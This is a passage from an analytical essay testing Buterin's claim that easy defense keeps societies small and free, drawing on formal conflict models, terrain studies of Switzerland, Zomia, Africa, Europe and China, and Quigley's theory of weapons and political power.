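When *m* is 0.5, the weaker rival is almost equal to the stronger one after three rounds. When *m* is 2, it has less than half a percent of the total after three rounds, and the stronger rival has effectively absorbed it. The same thing happens between every pair when there are more than two rivals, so adding rivals doesn't prevent this concentration if *m* is above 1.

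The income condition does depend on the number of rivals. If *N* identical rivals each divide their resources to maximize their long-run income, each spends a fraction *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*) on fighting. With an *m* of 0.5, that fraction is a third for two rivals and 47 percent for ten, because each has more to gain from the others and less of its own to lose. Adding rivals therefore leaves each with a smaller share of the total resources and leads each to spend more of that share on fighting.

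Suppose the total stock of resources is 100, each unit used for production yields one unit of income, and a community needs an income of 5 to survive. Without any fighting, the stock would support twenty communities. At an *m* of 0.2 it supports sixteen, at 0.5 ten, and at 0.9 only two. So rising decisiveness eliminates small communities well before the strongest takes everything. Poverty has a similar effect. If the stock were 50, it would support only five communities at an *m* of 0.5.

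According to Hirshleifer, an anarchy that breaks down may give way to a hierarchy, the outcome Buterin fears, or to "amorphy", Hirshleifer's term for a state in which nobody holds any territory. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves around too much to be worth guarding. As amorphy shows, separate communities can have things of their own only if they have some ability to hold them.

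Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objected that the model deals only with anarchies that settle disputes by violence. Neighbors can also bargain, trade or submit to a respected arbitrator. A value of *m* above 1 implies that rivals who fight over everything can't coexist, but rivals may have ways to avoid fighting.

### The advantage of already being there

The formula treats both sides alike and doesn't identify an attacker or a defender, so low decisiveness does not imply strong defense, though writers can easily confuse the two. In the table, the weaker rival caught up by taking resources from the stronger one.

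To represent defense, the formula needs something that favors the side in possession. Hirshleifer mentions in his 1989 paper that one could multiply each side's effort by a coefficient for its effectiveness. A holder advantage is a coefficient of this kind that goes to whoever already has the thing in dispute. If *d* now stands for that multiplier, *H* for the holder's effort and *A* for the attacker's, and if *m* is 1, the holder's chance of keeping its ground is

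*dH* / (*dH* + *A*)

An attacker needs *d* times the holder's effort to have an even chance, so the holder advantage is closely related to the cost ratio. If *m* is very large, the two are the same. The holder is then certain to win when *dH* is greater than *A* and certain to lose when it is smaller.

In the first of two made-up cases, a village with a strength of 1 faces a kingdom with a strength of 10. Without any holder advantage, the village has a 9 percent chance of keeping its land. If the multiplier *d* is 100, the chance rises to 91 percent, as supporters of the claim hope.

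In the second case, the holder is stronger than any single challenger. A ruler with a strength of 10 controls a province, and ten challengers with a strength of 1 each jointly try to take it. Without a holder advantage, they have an even chance. If *d* is 100, the ruler has a 99 percent chance of keeping the province. The same advantage that protected the village leaves the challengers almost no chance of removing the ruler.

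Over time, the same multiplier helps the strong holder more. If each faces ten separate attacks on these terms, the village has a 39 percent chance of surviving all of them and the ruler has a 91 percent chance. Even with an advantage of 100 to 1, the small community probably falls eventually, unless its early successes discourage later attackers.

In these models, indecisive conflict evens out shares, while an advantage for the holder preserves them, whether or not they are equal. The second result is the simplest form of the entrenchment objection: strong defenses keep a world plural if it already has many communities of similar strength, but they also preserve an existing empire. Shares can still drift apart through growth without conquest. A very unequal world becomes more equal in these models when the weak can take things from the strong, so the cost of weapons may matter at least as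 much as the strength of defenses.

Real technologies can change both *d* and *m* at once, and the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose *d* is 5, the holder has a strength of 1 and the attacker has a strength of 4. The multiplier raises the holder's effective strength to 5, making it the stronger side, so making conflict more decisive by raising *m* from 1 to 10 improves its chance from 56 to 90 percent. Against an attacker with a strength of 10, the holder is still the weaker side, and the same change cuts its chance from 33 percent to about 0.1 percent. A small community therefore benefits from more decisive conflict only if its defenses already make it stronger than its attacker.

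### Counting the survivors

Models of a contest between two sides fix the sides in advance. In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman argued that the appearance and disappearance of states after the Cold War puzzled theorists partly because they treated states as fixed units. He wanted a model to explain which states exist and how many there are, so he used complex adaptive systems modeling, which means simulating many actors that follow simple rules and seeing what patterns emerge from their interactions.

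The number of surviving states need not rise steadily as defense gets easier, as a toy example much simpler than Cederman's models shows. Eight states lie in a row, with strengths of 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. In each round, a state that is at least *b* times as strong as a neighbor takes it over and adds the neighbor's strength to its own.

- If *b* is 1, the states at the two ends swallow the six in the middle and reach strengths of 6 and 5. The stronger then takes the weaker, leaving one state.
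- If *b* is 1.5, the ends grow in the same way, but 6 is less than one and a half times 5. Two states survive.
- If *b* is 3, only the state with a strength of 3 can attack anyone. It takes the middle states one after another, reaches a strength of 9, and then takes the state with a strength of 2. One state survives.
- If *b* is 4, nobody can attack, and all eight survive.

Doubling the strength of defense from 1.5 to 3 turns a world of two states into an empire. The stronger defense stopped the second-largest state, the only one that could have held off the largest, from growing. A defensive advantage protects small units from moderately strong neighbors first. If it protects them only from those neighbors, it may leave them facing one very strong neighbor with no rival. The result would differ if the six small states formed an alliance, or if conquest used up more strength than it added.

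The outcome also depends on which states are neighbors. If *b* is 1.5 but the two strongest states start side by side and the stronger moves first, it conquers its rival immediately and then the whole row. A single run of a simulation therefore proves little. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, a later modeling study, lists Cederman's book among earlier work on the growth of large polities and criticizes most of that work for looking only at the size of polities and relying on a small number of runs.

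*Trilateral Politics in Hierarchy, War, and State Formation*, a more recent paper, supports the suspicion that a third party affects the results. It compares models with different numbers of actors and finds that the number assumed can shape the conclusions people draw about war and state formation. In its model, war is at least 2.5 times as likely to bring about political integration as the hope of economic gains. If real states behave similarly, reducing the danger of war would weaken the larger of these two pressures toward bigger units, but the hope of economic gains would remain.

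### What happens when both sides spend more?

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the defensive advantage usually isn't the fixed number assumed so far. If the balance were a single ratio, and $3 million of attacking forces could just overcome $1 million of defending forces, then $6 million could just overcome $2 million. The paper gives the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so paying for the second half more than doubles the protection. Germany got past France's Maginot Line in 1940 by going around it, and cost seems to have been a significant reason France had not extended it.

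In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at a certain number of points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which it will choose. The defender has an edge at each point, so the attacker needs a larger force there to break through. But only so many troops can usefully fight at one point. Under these assumptions, the defender does best to spread its forces evenly, and the attacker does best to fill as many points as possible to that limit.

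Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which increasing both sides' forces first helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defense, then helps the defender fill them. Suppose a front has ten points, no more than one division fits at any point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it has to overcome. With one division on each side, the defender has 0.1 of a division at every point. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. With three divisions on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do.

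Once the defender has five divisions, it has half a division at every point, and even a fully packed attack fails. A hundred attacking divisions would do no better than five, because the rest would have nowhere to fight. A small community that can saturate its front is therefore safe from an opponent of any size, which no fixed ratio could guarantee. The force it needs depends on the length of the front. With only one point to guard, as at the head of a valley, half a division would be enough, instead of five. This explains the value of a narrow pass better than saying that it multiplies the defender's strength by some number.

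The model has only one round, though, and an attacker with a hundred divisions can attack in waves. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Even if the pattern holds, defenders might lose the guarantee against an attacker of any size, since each wave could wear them down.

Small units are also less likely to reach saturation. If four square villages with 40 guards each stand alone, each has 10 guards per side. If they merge into one large square, their 160 guards cover a perimeter equal to eight of the original sides, with 20 guards for each. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a related suggestion by Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay that defense may be harder in conflicts between small-scale societies, such as bands of hunter-gatherers, than between countries. If that is right, very small communities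 would tend to be in the range where attack is easy, even with the same weapons and terrain.

The same reasoning applies to flaws in software. Attackers look for "zero days", flaws that the people responsible for fixing the software haven't found yet. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search at random with equal effort. If each side finds one, the attacker will on average have 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the attacker will have 2.5, and if each finds nine, 0.9 again. When the defender finds all ten, the attacker has none, however hard it searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that better tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later, though even the early effect is uncertain. Tools that lead both sides to the same flaws would help the defender. Defenders will benefit later only if they find most flaws faster than programmers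 add new ones.

Small actors may have an advantage here that they lack on a battlefield. The "defender" in this model is everyone with an interest in fixing the program, so when a large company finds a flaw, a village clinic that uses the same program also benefits if the clinic installs the update. A clinic that depends on software few others use gets much less of this help.

Saturation isn't always possible. For missiles fired at a warship, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula in which each interceptor has some chance of stopping the missile it aims at. If that chance is 90 percent and every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. A solid wall of interceptors would prevent this, but the interceptors would get in each other's way. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides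 spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn, but both researchers consider this far from certain.

These results complicate the advice to speed up defensive technology. Economic growth or cheaper production can shift the balance simply by giving both sides more of the weapons they already have. And a program that moves a field from very low to moderate effort on both sides may take it into the range where attackers do best. In Trager's model, the worst outcomes also fall in a middle range, but there the reason is the cost of the large armies that states need to keep the peace.

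### Politics inside the unit

In most of these models, a village or a state is a single actor that decides how much to fight, bears the whole burden and enjoys the whole gain. Real communities contain people who would rather let someone else do the fighting, and including them in the model changes Hirshleifer's main result.

*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) adds this collective action problem to the model. A member who fights bears the burden personally but shares the winnings with the whole group, so each member has a reason to hold back. Rivals can then coexist even when *m* is above 1, although their balance becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. The apparent sharp limit on pluralism therefore depends on the assumption that every group acts as one. This may also mean that a ruler who can conscript reluctant subjects threatens his neighbors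 more than a looser community of the same size does.

A model can correctly predict how many political units survive without showing who rules inside them. Ten valleys count as ten units whether each is ruled by one family or holds elections. *Growing Sovereignty* (Cederman and Girardin, 2005) partly addresses this gap. It models the shift in early modern Europe from indirect rule, where a king governs through local powerholders, to direct rule by his own officials, and its simulated states have varying numbers of organizational levels. A king who replaces his barons with officials can take away most of the barons' independence without changing the map, so a model that counts only states would show no change.

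The holder advantage has the same problem. A mountain range on the frontier protects a government against foreign armies but does little against a crowd in its own capital, while a castle protects its lord against both. A model would need two holder advantages to represent this difference, one against foreign attack and one against revolt, and a new technology could raise one without raising the other.

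## Have mountains and seas kept societies small and free?

Terrain is the main evidence Buterin offers for his claim about politics. Mountains give a defensive advantage that lasts for centuries and that nobody invented, so good government can't have produced it. If communities behind mountains or water have stayed smaller and freer than similar communities on open land, easy defense is a plausible reason. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin says the aim of d/acc is to use technology to make the world more like mountains and rivers and less like the Mongolian steppe.

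Mountains stop armies, but they also make farming harder, trade slower and government more expensive. A hill village may be independent because nobody could take it, because it has nothing worth taking, or because reaching it to collect taxes is too much trouble. Only the first reason is about defense in the ordinary sense.

### Switzerland

Nielsen quotes Buterin as writing that people often consider Switzerland "the closest thing the real world has to a classical-liberal governance utopia". Power there is dispersed. *Swiss Political System*, an essay on an online forum, counts 548 referendums open to a voter in the city of Zurich over twenty years. Of these, 181 were federal, 176 cantonal and 191 municipal, so two-thirds concerned only the voter's own canton or city. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, notes that the 1848 constitution made the central government responsible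 for defense, trade and legal matters and left the rest to the cantons and communes.

*An Economic Theory of Switzerland* (2011) traces federalism and direct democracy to the country's fractured geography. This fits the early history well. The valley communities around Lake Lucerne governed themselves partly through open-air assemblies, and in 1315 they ambushed a Habsburg army at Morgarten, where the road ran between a lake and a steep slope.

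But many people in the old Swiss Confederation were not free. Until 1798 the cantons ruled subject territories, some of them jointly. Bern took Vaud in 1536 and governed it through bailiffs for more than 250 years. Uri, a mountain canton where male citizens voted in an assembly, ruled the Leventina, a valley across the Gotthard pass. When the Leventina rebelled in 1755, Uri occupied it, executed the leaders and took away its remaining privileges. Uri and the Leventina were both in the Alps, but only Uri had self-government.

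Switzerland's subject territories gained equality when its defenses failed. French armies overran the country in 1798 and the old order collapsed. Napoleon's settlement of 1803 then made Vaud, Thurgau, Aargau and Ticino (which includes the Leventina) full cantons. The invasion also did harm, since the French looted the country and tried to run it from the center. But the defenses that had protected Bern's independence had also protected its rule over Vaud.

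More recently, cantonal autonomy has also protected the exclusion of women from voting. Swiss women gained the federal vote only in 1971. In the small mountain canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept voting against letting women vote on cantonal matters until the country's highest court overruled them in 1990.

The Alps also run through Savoy and Tyrol, where dukes and Habsburgs ruled for centuries, so Alpine terrain doesn't reliably produce self-government. Most Swiss don't live behind a mountain pass either. Zurich and Bern lie on the lower plateau to the north. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023), a study of how terrain shapes states, mentions that Switzerland planned to retreat to a redoubt in the central Alps if Germany invaded during the Second World War. It compares this plan with the twelve battles Italy and Austria-Hungary fought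 along the Isonzo river in the First World War, which suggest how heavy the losses from attacking such a position would have been. The plan would probably have made conquest unattractive, but it would have left most of the population outside the redoubt.

### The highlands of Southeast Asia

The highlands of Zomia stretch from central Vietnam to northeastern India and include parts of southwestern China. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), James C. Scott argued that the ancestors of many peoples there had fled the rice-growing kingdoms of the valleys to escape taxes, forced labor, conscription and slavery. He therefore rejected the view that these peoples were simply remnants of an earlier stage of history.

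On his account, they also organized their lives to stay out of reach. They moved their fields every few years and grew root crops, which can stay in the ground until needed and are harder to seize than stored rice. Their communities split up easily, so a king had trouble finding a chief he could bribe, threaten or hold responsible for the rest.

Scott's hill farmers made conquest unprofitable mainly by scattering and leaving raiders little to take, whereas villagers behind a wall across a pass have to beat the raiders. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues draw on similar ideas when they note that early states needed a food surplus that rulers could seize, and that agrarian states had difficulty projecting power into rugged land because coercion there took too many resources.

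Historians have questioned how much of this was deliberate. Victor Lieberman, a specialist on Southeast Asia, argued in a 2010 review of the book that Scott had exaggerated both the flight from the valleys and the influence of lowland states on hill life. He pointed to the interior of Borneo, where people lived in many of the same ways without a comparably powerful lowland kingdom to flee. If he is right, some hill societies were stateless because the land couldn't support a state, and strong defense explains less of their independence. The hill peoples left few written records, so their motives are hard to establish.

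Stateless societies were not always equal, either. The anthropologist Edmund Leach found in the 1950s that Kachin communities in northern Burma moved between rule by hereditary chiefs and a more egalitarian order. In the Liangshan mountains of southwestern China, a hereditary aristocracy among the Nuosu people held slaves, many of them captured from the lowlands. The terrain kept out imperial officials, along with anyone who might have freed the slaves, and the system lasted until the Chinese government abolished it in the 1950s.

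Scott limited his argument to the period before about 1950. After that, all-weather roads, aircraft and modern communications let governments reach the hills much more easily. The advantage mountains gave had therefore depended on what the state could do as well as on the terrain.

### Hills and slave raiders

The best quantitative evidence that terrain protected vulnerable people comes from Africa. *Ruggedness* (Nunn and Puga 2012) examines the four slave trades (Atlantic, Saharan, Red Sea and Indian Ocean) that forced more than 18 million people out of Africa between 1400 and 1900. Most captives were taken when one group raided another. Hills and caves gave people places to hide, and high ground let them see raiders coming. The Dogon of present-day Mali used ridges and broken ground this way, and the Bassari of Senegal hid in a cave from Fulani raids.

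Nunn and Puga measured such terrain with an index that ecologists had designed to identify land where prey can hide. For each point on a grid with points slightly less than a kilometer apart, they squared the differences in height between it and its eight neighbors, added the squares and took the square root. A country's ruggedness is the average over its land, in hundreds of meters. The Netherlands scores 0.04, Italy 2.46, Nepal 5.04 and Lesotho 6.20.

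Across 49 African countries, ruggedness alone accounts for 29 percent of the variation in slave exports relative to a country's area. The relationship remains after adjusting for population density in 1400, soil, climate and the distance to slave markets, so it does not seem to arise simply because fewer people lived in rugged countries. The estimates imply that raising an average African country's ruggedness by one standard deviation, from about 1.1 to 2.4, would have cut the number of people taken by more than 80 percent.

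Nunn and Puga then looked at income per person in 170 countries in 2000. Outside Africa, each additional unit of ruggedness is associated with about 18 percent lower income, as one would expect if hills make farming, building and transport more expensive. Within Africa, it is associated with about 21 percent higher income. Most of the difference between Africa and the rest of the world disappears once the calculation includes slave exports, and what remains is not statistically significant. Consistent with this, ruggedness helped most in West Africa, where the slave trades did the greatest damage, and had no positive effect in North Africa, which they barely touched.

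In "Ruggedness: The Blessing of Bad Geography in Africa," Nathan Nunn and Diego Puga estimate that one standard deviation of extra ruggedness, by reducing slave exports, raised a typical African country's income from $1,784 to $2,531 per person. Because the estimate compares countries with different histories, something they didn't measure could account for part of the difference. The result held up when they tested several alternative explanations, including diamonds, tropical climate and which colonial power had ruled the country.

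The study measures enslavement and later wealth. It doesn't directly measure how many independent communities survived or how they governed themselves. But escaping enslavement is about as basic a gain in freedom as anyone could have, and the people who escaped were small actors facing armed raiders. The study strongly supports the refusal argument, at least when attackers want captives and can look for easier ones elsewhere.

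Hills were less useful against an attacker who wanted to rule. In the sample, 89.5 percent of African countries came under colonial rule, compared with 44.1 percent elsewhere. Lesotho, the most rugged of the four countries listed above, was one of them. Its founder, Moshoeshoe, never lost the flat-topped mountain of Thaba Bosiu, despite repeated attacks in the nineteenth century. But his people also needed their farmland in the plains below. The neighboring Orange Free State seized much of it, and in 1868 he accepted British protection.

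### Islands and sea powers

Buterin takes his other geographic argument from the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime with continental powers. As he summarized it to 80,000 Hours, a power protected by the sea is more likely to value freedom, trade and openness to foreigners. He said that people on the steppe must conquer or be conquered, and that their politics reflects this. One common explanation is that an island can rely on a navy, which is of little use for occupying its own towns, while a state with open land borders needs a large army, which its ruler can also use against his subjects.

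Britain is the standard example, and it shows why the effects on other countries matter as well as those on the protected one. The Channel helped Britain develop parliamentary government without a large standing army at home. It also let Britain spend more on ships and overseas campaigns, and by the early 1920s the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land. The security that kept Britain independent thus helped it end the independence of many other states. Jervis's warning that a very safe state can exploit the rest applies here.

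The sea also protected Japan, but its politics were quite different. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, enforced hereditary ranks and kept foreign contact to a minimum for more than two centuries. Later governments opened the country and built an empire in Asia. Buterin's ideal combines protection from invasion with easy trade, which the shoguns rejected, but a ruler who is safe from invasion is also better able to refuse trade.

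The Netherlands is nearly the flattest country in Nunn and Puga's data, yet from the late sixteenth century the Dutch Republic was decentralized, commercial and unusually tolerant. It had natural water defenses, and the Dutch could also flood their fields to stop an army. It also had a navy and a colonial empire.

How well water protects a society depends heavily on ships. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues rule out conquest across more than about 330 kilometers of sea in their model of how states grew between 1000 BCE and 1500 CE. They explain that before the early fifteenth century, ships were not sturdy enough to carry military forces over long stretches of rough water, and that no navy dominated an ocean until the sixteenth. After that, whoever had the best ships could send forces across the sea. The Atlantic protected the peoples of the Americas from European armies for thousands of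 years, until European ships could carry those armies across it.

### Divided Europe, united China

Europe and China should be a good test of whether terrain affects the number of independent states. Europe has had many competing states for most of the past 1,500 years, while China has usually had one. In the 1990s, the geographer Jared Diamond attributed the difference to "fractured land", arguing that mountains, forests and an indented coastline made Europe hard to unite.

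The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that more than 37 percent of modern China is mountainous, compared with just over 10 percent of Europe. Even in the traditional farming regions south of the Great Wall, about a third of the land lies above 1,000 meters, compared with around 6 percent in Europe.

They argue that the location of mountains matters more than their number. The Alps and the Pyrenees separate regions that could each support a strong state, such as France, Spain and Italy. China's highest ground lies mostly in the south and west, which leaves the great northern plain undivided. Whoever controlled that plain could outmatch everyone else.

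To test this, they divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagonal cells, each with a radius of 28 kilometers, about a day's walk. Their main simulations cover the 28,822 cells of Eurasia and its surroundings, of which 1,415 are in China and 1,285 in Western Europe. Every cell starts as an independent state. Richer cells get into border conflicts more often, and the winner of a war takes the disputed cell. Border regions can also break away.

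The rule for deciding a war is a close relative of Tullock's formula, with each side's total farm output in place of its fighting effort. If state *i* has an output of *Y*ᵢ, its opponent *j* has *Y*ⱼ, and *g* measures how much the terrain and climate hinder conquest, then state *i* wins with probability

*Y*ᵢ / [(*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ) × (1 + *g*)]

In this model, a war between two states leaves the border unchanged with probability *g* / (1 + *g*), where *g* is 0 on flat ground in a mild climate and higher where the terrain or climate is harsher. Suppose one state is nine times as productive as its neighbor. If *g* is 0, the more productive state wins 90 percent of the time and its neighbor wins 10 percent. If *g* is 4, the more productive state wins only 18 percent of the time, its neighbor wins 2 percent, and 80 percent of wars leave the border unchanged.

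In this formula, rough ground lowers both sides' chances of taking territory by the same proportion, so it doesn't favor the holder over the attacker. The large state is still nine times as likely to win as the small one. The small state does gain time, during which other states may grow strong enough to check the large one. The large state's own border cells are also safer.

With realistic terrain, the model usually produces a unified China and a divided Europe. Either terrain or the distribution of good farmland is enough on its own to create this difference. Northern China had one dominant region of very productive land, and Europe did not. The two regions moved toward unification at the same pace only when the researchers neutralized both factors. An earlier presentation of the work, *The Fractured Land Hypothesis* (2020), reported 19 runs of the main model, so the pattern is less likely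 to have come from a chance sequence of wars.

This supports a link between terrain and the number of states, but Buterin's argument needs a somewhat different link. In the model, Europe develops medium-sized states, each with a defensible core and enough farmland to match its rivals. The terrain did not protect small communities within those cores from their own rulers. The Pyrenees, for example, kept the Spanish out but didn't protect a French village from the French king. Terrain that broke the land into very small pieces would have had a different effect. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues contrast Europe's medium-sized states with the many tiny, fragile ones of Southeast Asia.

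Having several states can still help the people inside them, because a dissenter can leave. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris after leaving England, then went home when the book made him enemies in France. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that political division gave Europe a competitive market for ideas, whereas a single empire could suppress unwelcome ones more easily. Neither state has to be free in general, but the second must be nearby, beyond the first ruler's reach and willing to let the dissenter in.

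The model also leaves out alliances and improvements in military technology, and it predicts faster growth of states in Africa and the Americas than occurred. The researchers suggest that disease in Africa and the slow spread of maize in the Americas may explain the difference. The political scientist Victoria Hui has argued that neither China's unification nor Europe's division was inevitable, and China did go through long periods of division. The model allows for this by giving probabilities of different outcomes.

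### The steppe

On the Eurasian steppe, mounted archers could gather quickly, attack farms and towns across open country, and leave before a slower army arrived. If the claim is right, people exposed to such attacks should end up in large states.

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has collected evidence that mountains and seas have kept societies small and free. In a 2009 paper he counted more than sixty empires before 1800 that controlled at least a million square kilometers at their peak. Over 90 percent arose in or next to the belt of dry land that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi, where herders and farmers lived side by side. He argued that attacks by each group pushed the other to organize on a larger scale.

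Turchin and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the model, horse-related military technology spreads outward from the steppe. Where it arrives, war becomes more intense, and societies with institutions that can hold large populations together tend to replace those without them. The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16 percent. Trade and farming also spread along some of the same routes, so the good fit doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. But it is the best quantitative evidence here for one half of the claim, that easier attack leads to larger political units.

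The direction of the threat matters as well, because one large threat from one direction gives people a reason to pay for a single army under a single command, while threats from many directions can be more than one central government can handle. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2017) argue that the danger from the steppe was an important reason China kept reuniting. They think the threats Europe faced from several sides, particularly in the first millennium, doomed the Roman Empire and helped defeat later attempts to restore it.

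The fall of Rome complicates the claim that easy attack leads to fewer, larger states. Easy attack had helped build large empires near the steppe, but Rome's frontiers became too hard to hold, and western Europe eventually split into more independent states. The effect of easy attack on the number of states depends partly on whether the weaker side is a village or an empire.

The steppe was not uniformly despotic either. Open land exposes people to attack, but it also gives them room to escape a ruler. From the late Middle Ages, runaway serfs and others formed Cossack communities on the grasslands north of the Black Sea that elected their own leaders and raided their neighbors.

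### What about government inside the state?

None of these studies measures democracy. The closest result in Nunn and Puga comes from a test of whether the slave trades had weakened the rule of law, measured by a World Bank index on which most countries score between −2.5 and 2.5. With slave exports, climate and other factors held constant, each additional unit of ruggedness goes with a score about 0.15 lower. The difference in ruggedness between the Netherlands and Italy would correspond to a difference of about 0.36 in the score. The rule of law is not the same as democracy, and ruggedness was only a background factor in this calculation, but the result gives no sign that mountains generally make countries freer.

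A government that can't reach its mountains may face armed opponents there instead of peaceful local democracies. James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), estimated that an otherwise typical country has about a 13 percent chance of civil war over a decade if half its land is mountainous, and about half that chance if it has almost no mountains. The estimate shows that defensible terrain can divide armed power within a state without making anyone safer, but not whether people in the mountains were freer, since some rebels fight oppressive governments and others want to impose their own.

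Seas look better than mountains in this respect, possibly for reasons that have little to do with defense. In *The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy* (2022), John Gerring and colleagues found that countries with better access to natural harbors tend to be more democratic today. Harbors make it easier for ships to land, which opens a coast to outsiders, including hostile ones. The finding fits Buterin's emphasis on trade better than his emphasis on barriers.

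### From terrain to technology

Mountains can't be moved, so they protect only the places where they stand. A defensive invention can spread to everyone who can afford it, including an empire on the plain. The terrain studies mostly compare protected places with unprotected ones, so they can't show what would happen if every place became harder to attack at once. The nearest guide is the fractured-land model's formula for rough ground, under which borders change less often and large states keep their territory.

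Terrain also hinders a government's own officials. The slopes that slowed foreign armies in Zomia also slowed tax collectors and recruiting sergeants, which may have done more for the hill peoples' freedom than any advantage in battle. Many defensive technologies don't limit a government's power at home. A missile shield over a capital, for example, does nothing to restrict the police. Encryption on a private phone is more like terrain, because it can keep out the owner's government as well as a foreign thief. For freedom inside a state, the lesson of terrain applies best to defenses that ordinary people control and their own rulers can't easily get past.

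People who live on rugged land are usually poor, and their poverty also helps protect them. Scott's hill farmers were safe partly because they owned little that a king could use. Technology could protect a community without making it poor, but a rich community is a more tempting target, so it would need stronger defenses than a poor one.

Roads and aircraft weakened the protection of hills, and better ships weakened that of the sea, in some places within a few generations. Communities that had relied on these barriers for centuries could do little to restore them. A community that relies on a defensive technology may have even less time to respond when attackers find a way around it, though technology, unlike a mountain, can be improved.

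## Did defensive weapons spread power, or did cheap ones?

Castles and rifles both made it easier to hold ground against a stronger enemy. But a few lords owned the castles, and most of their subjects were peasants with no say in government. By the late nineteenth century, millions of ordinary men in Europe and America owned a rifle or had carried one as soldiers, and many of them could vote. If easy defense by itself made people freer, castles and rifles should have had similar effects.

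The American historian Carroll Quigley, in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), explained such differences by separating two properties of weapons. Whether weapons favor attack or defense influences the number and size of political units, and whether ordinary people can buy and use those weapons influences how authoritarian each unit is. If he is right, defensive weapons produce many independent units, but only cheap weapons spread power within them.

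### Quigley's two relationships

Quigley judged defensive weapons by how well they let their owners refuse orders and keep refusing. If a baron refuses a king's order, the king has to get past the baron's walls to enforce it. When defense is strong, rulers lose control of distant places, and political units become smaller and more numerous. If this goes on long enough, the state disappears and all authority becomes private. Quigley thought this had happened in Europe around 1000 BCE and again around 1000 CE.

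Greater offensive power lets a ruler compel obedience over a wider area, so political units merge into larger ones. Quigley linked periods of growing offensive power to the first states, the Bronze Age empires, the classical empires such as Rome and Han China, the national states of nineteenth-century Europe, and the "continental blocs" of about 1950.

Quigley's other relationship links politics to the cost of weapons and the training they require. A weapon is "amateur" if an ordinary man can buy it with no more than a year's savings and learn to use it well in weeks or months. "Specialist" weapons are expensive and take much longer to master. When most men have weapons as good as anyone's, a minority can't easily force the majority to obey, so politics tends toward equality and majority rule. Quigley called the years around 1880 the golden age of amateur weapons. An American could then buy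 a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100, which most men could save within a year. Around 1100, by contrast, the best weapons were the armored knight and the castle, and fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them.

Combining the two relationships gives four kinds of political order. Quigley did not draw up this table himself, and placing the examples in it takes some judgment.

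| | Defense has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to use | Many small units, with power widely shared in each. Example: riflemen of about 1880 defending their own land | A few large units, with power widely shared in each. Example: citizen armies with rifles, traveling by rail |
| Expensive and hard to use | Many small units, each ruled by a few people. Example: the castle of about 1100 | A few large units, each ruled by a few people. Examples: siege artillery, tanks and aircraft |

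Buterin favors the upper left corner. Cost may separate the Swiss, whom he includes, from the feudal lords, whom he excludes, since a Swiss farmer could afford a pike but not a castle.

### Castles, cannon and rifles

Castles fit their place in the table well. Henry II of England spent about £1,400 on the castle at Orford between 1165 and 1173. A laborer then earned about a penny a day, so at 240 pence to the pound, the castle cost more than 330,000 days' wages. A timber castle on a mound of earth cost far less, but its owner still needed many laborers and some trained fighters. Quigley estimated that it took more than a hundred peasants to support one mounted fighter in this period.

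The civil war of King Stephen's reign (1135–1154) shows that easy defense could hurt those peasants. Royal control broke down, and lords built castles without permission. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, which monks were still writing at Peterborough, describes lords forcing people to build the castles and then torturing them for their money. England had become more decentralized, but probably less free for most of its inhabitants. When Henry II succeeded Stephen, he had many of the new castles pulled down.

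Stone walls had a different effect when many people owned them together. If a town of 1,000 households spent as much on walls as Henry did at Orford, and spread the cost over twenty years, each household would pay about 17 days' wages a year. Many medieval towns paid for walls, governed themselves behind them, and freed serfs who had lived there for a year and a day. Rich merchants usually ran these towns, so they were hardly democracies. But they show that Quigley's test of what one man can save in a year is too narrow, because a weapon that no individual can afford may still spread power if people can share its cost and keep control of it.

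Siege artillery weakened private castles, and Quigley considered them obsolete by 1580. Early cannons were expensive too, so kings gained more from them than peasants did. Military engineers then restored much of the defender's advantage with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, which were so costly that they could ruin a small state. The historian Geoffrey Parker gives the example of Siena, a republic that spent so heavily on new fortifications in the 1550s that it had little left for an army to relieve them. Partly as a result, its enemies starved the city into surrender in 1555, and Florence absorbed it.

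The rifle is the best example of a cheap weapon that helped small communities defend themselves against larger powers. In 1880 the Cape Colony ordered the Basotho, the people of present-day Lesotho, to hand in their guns. Many refused and fought from the mountains, and a settlement in 1881 let them keep their weapons if they registered them and paid a fee. In the same months, the Boers of the Transvaal, farmers who fought with their own rifles, defeated British troops and won back their self-government.

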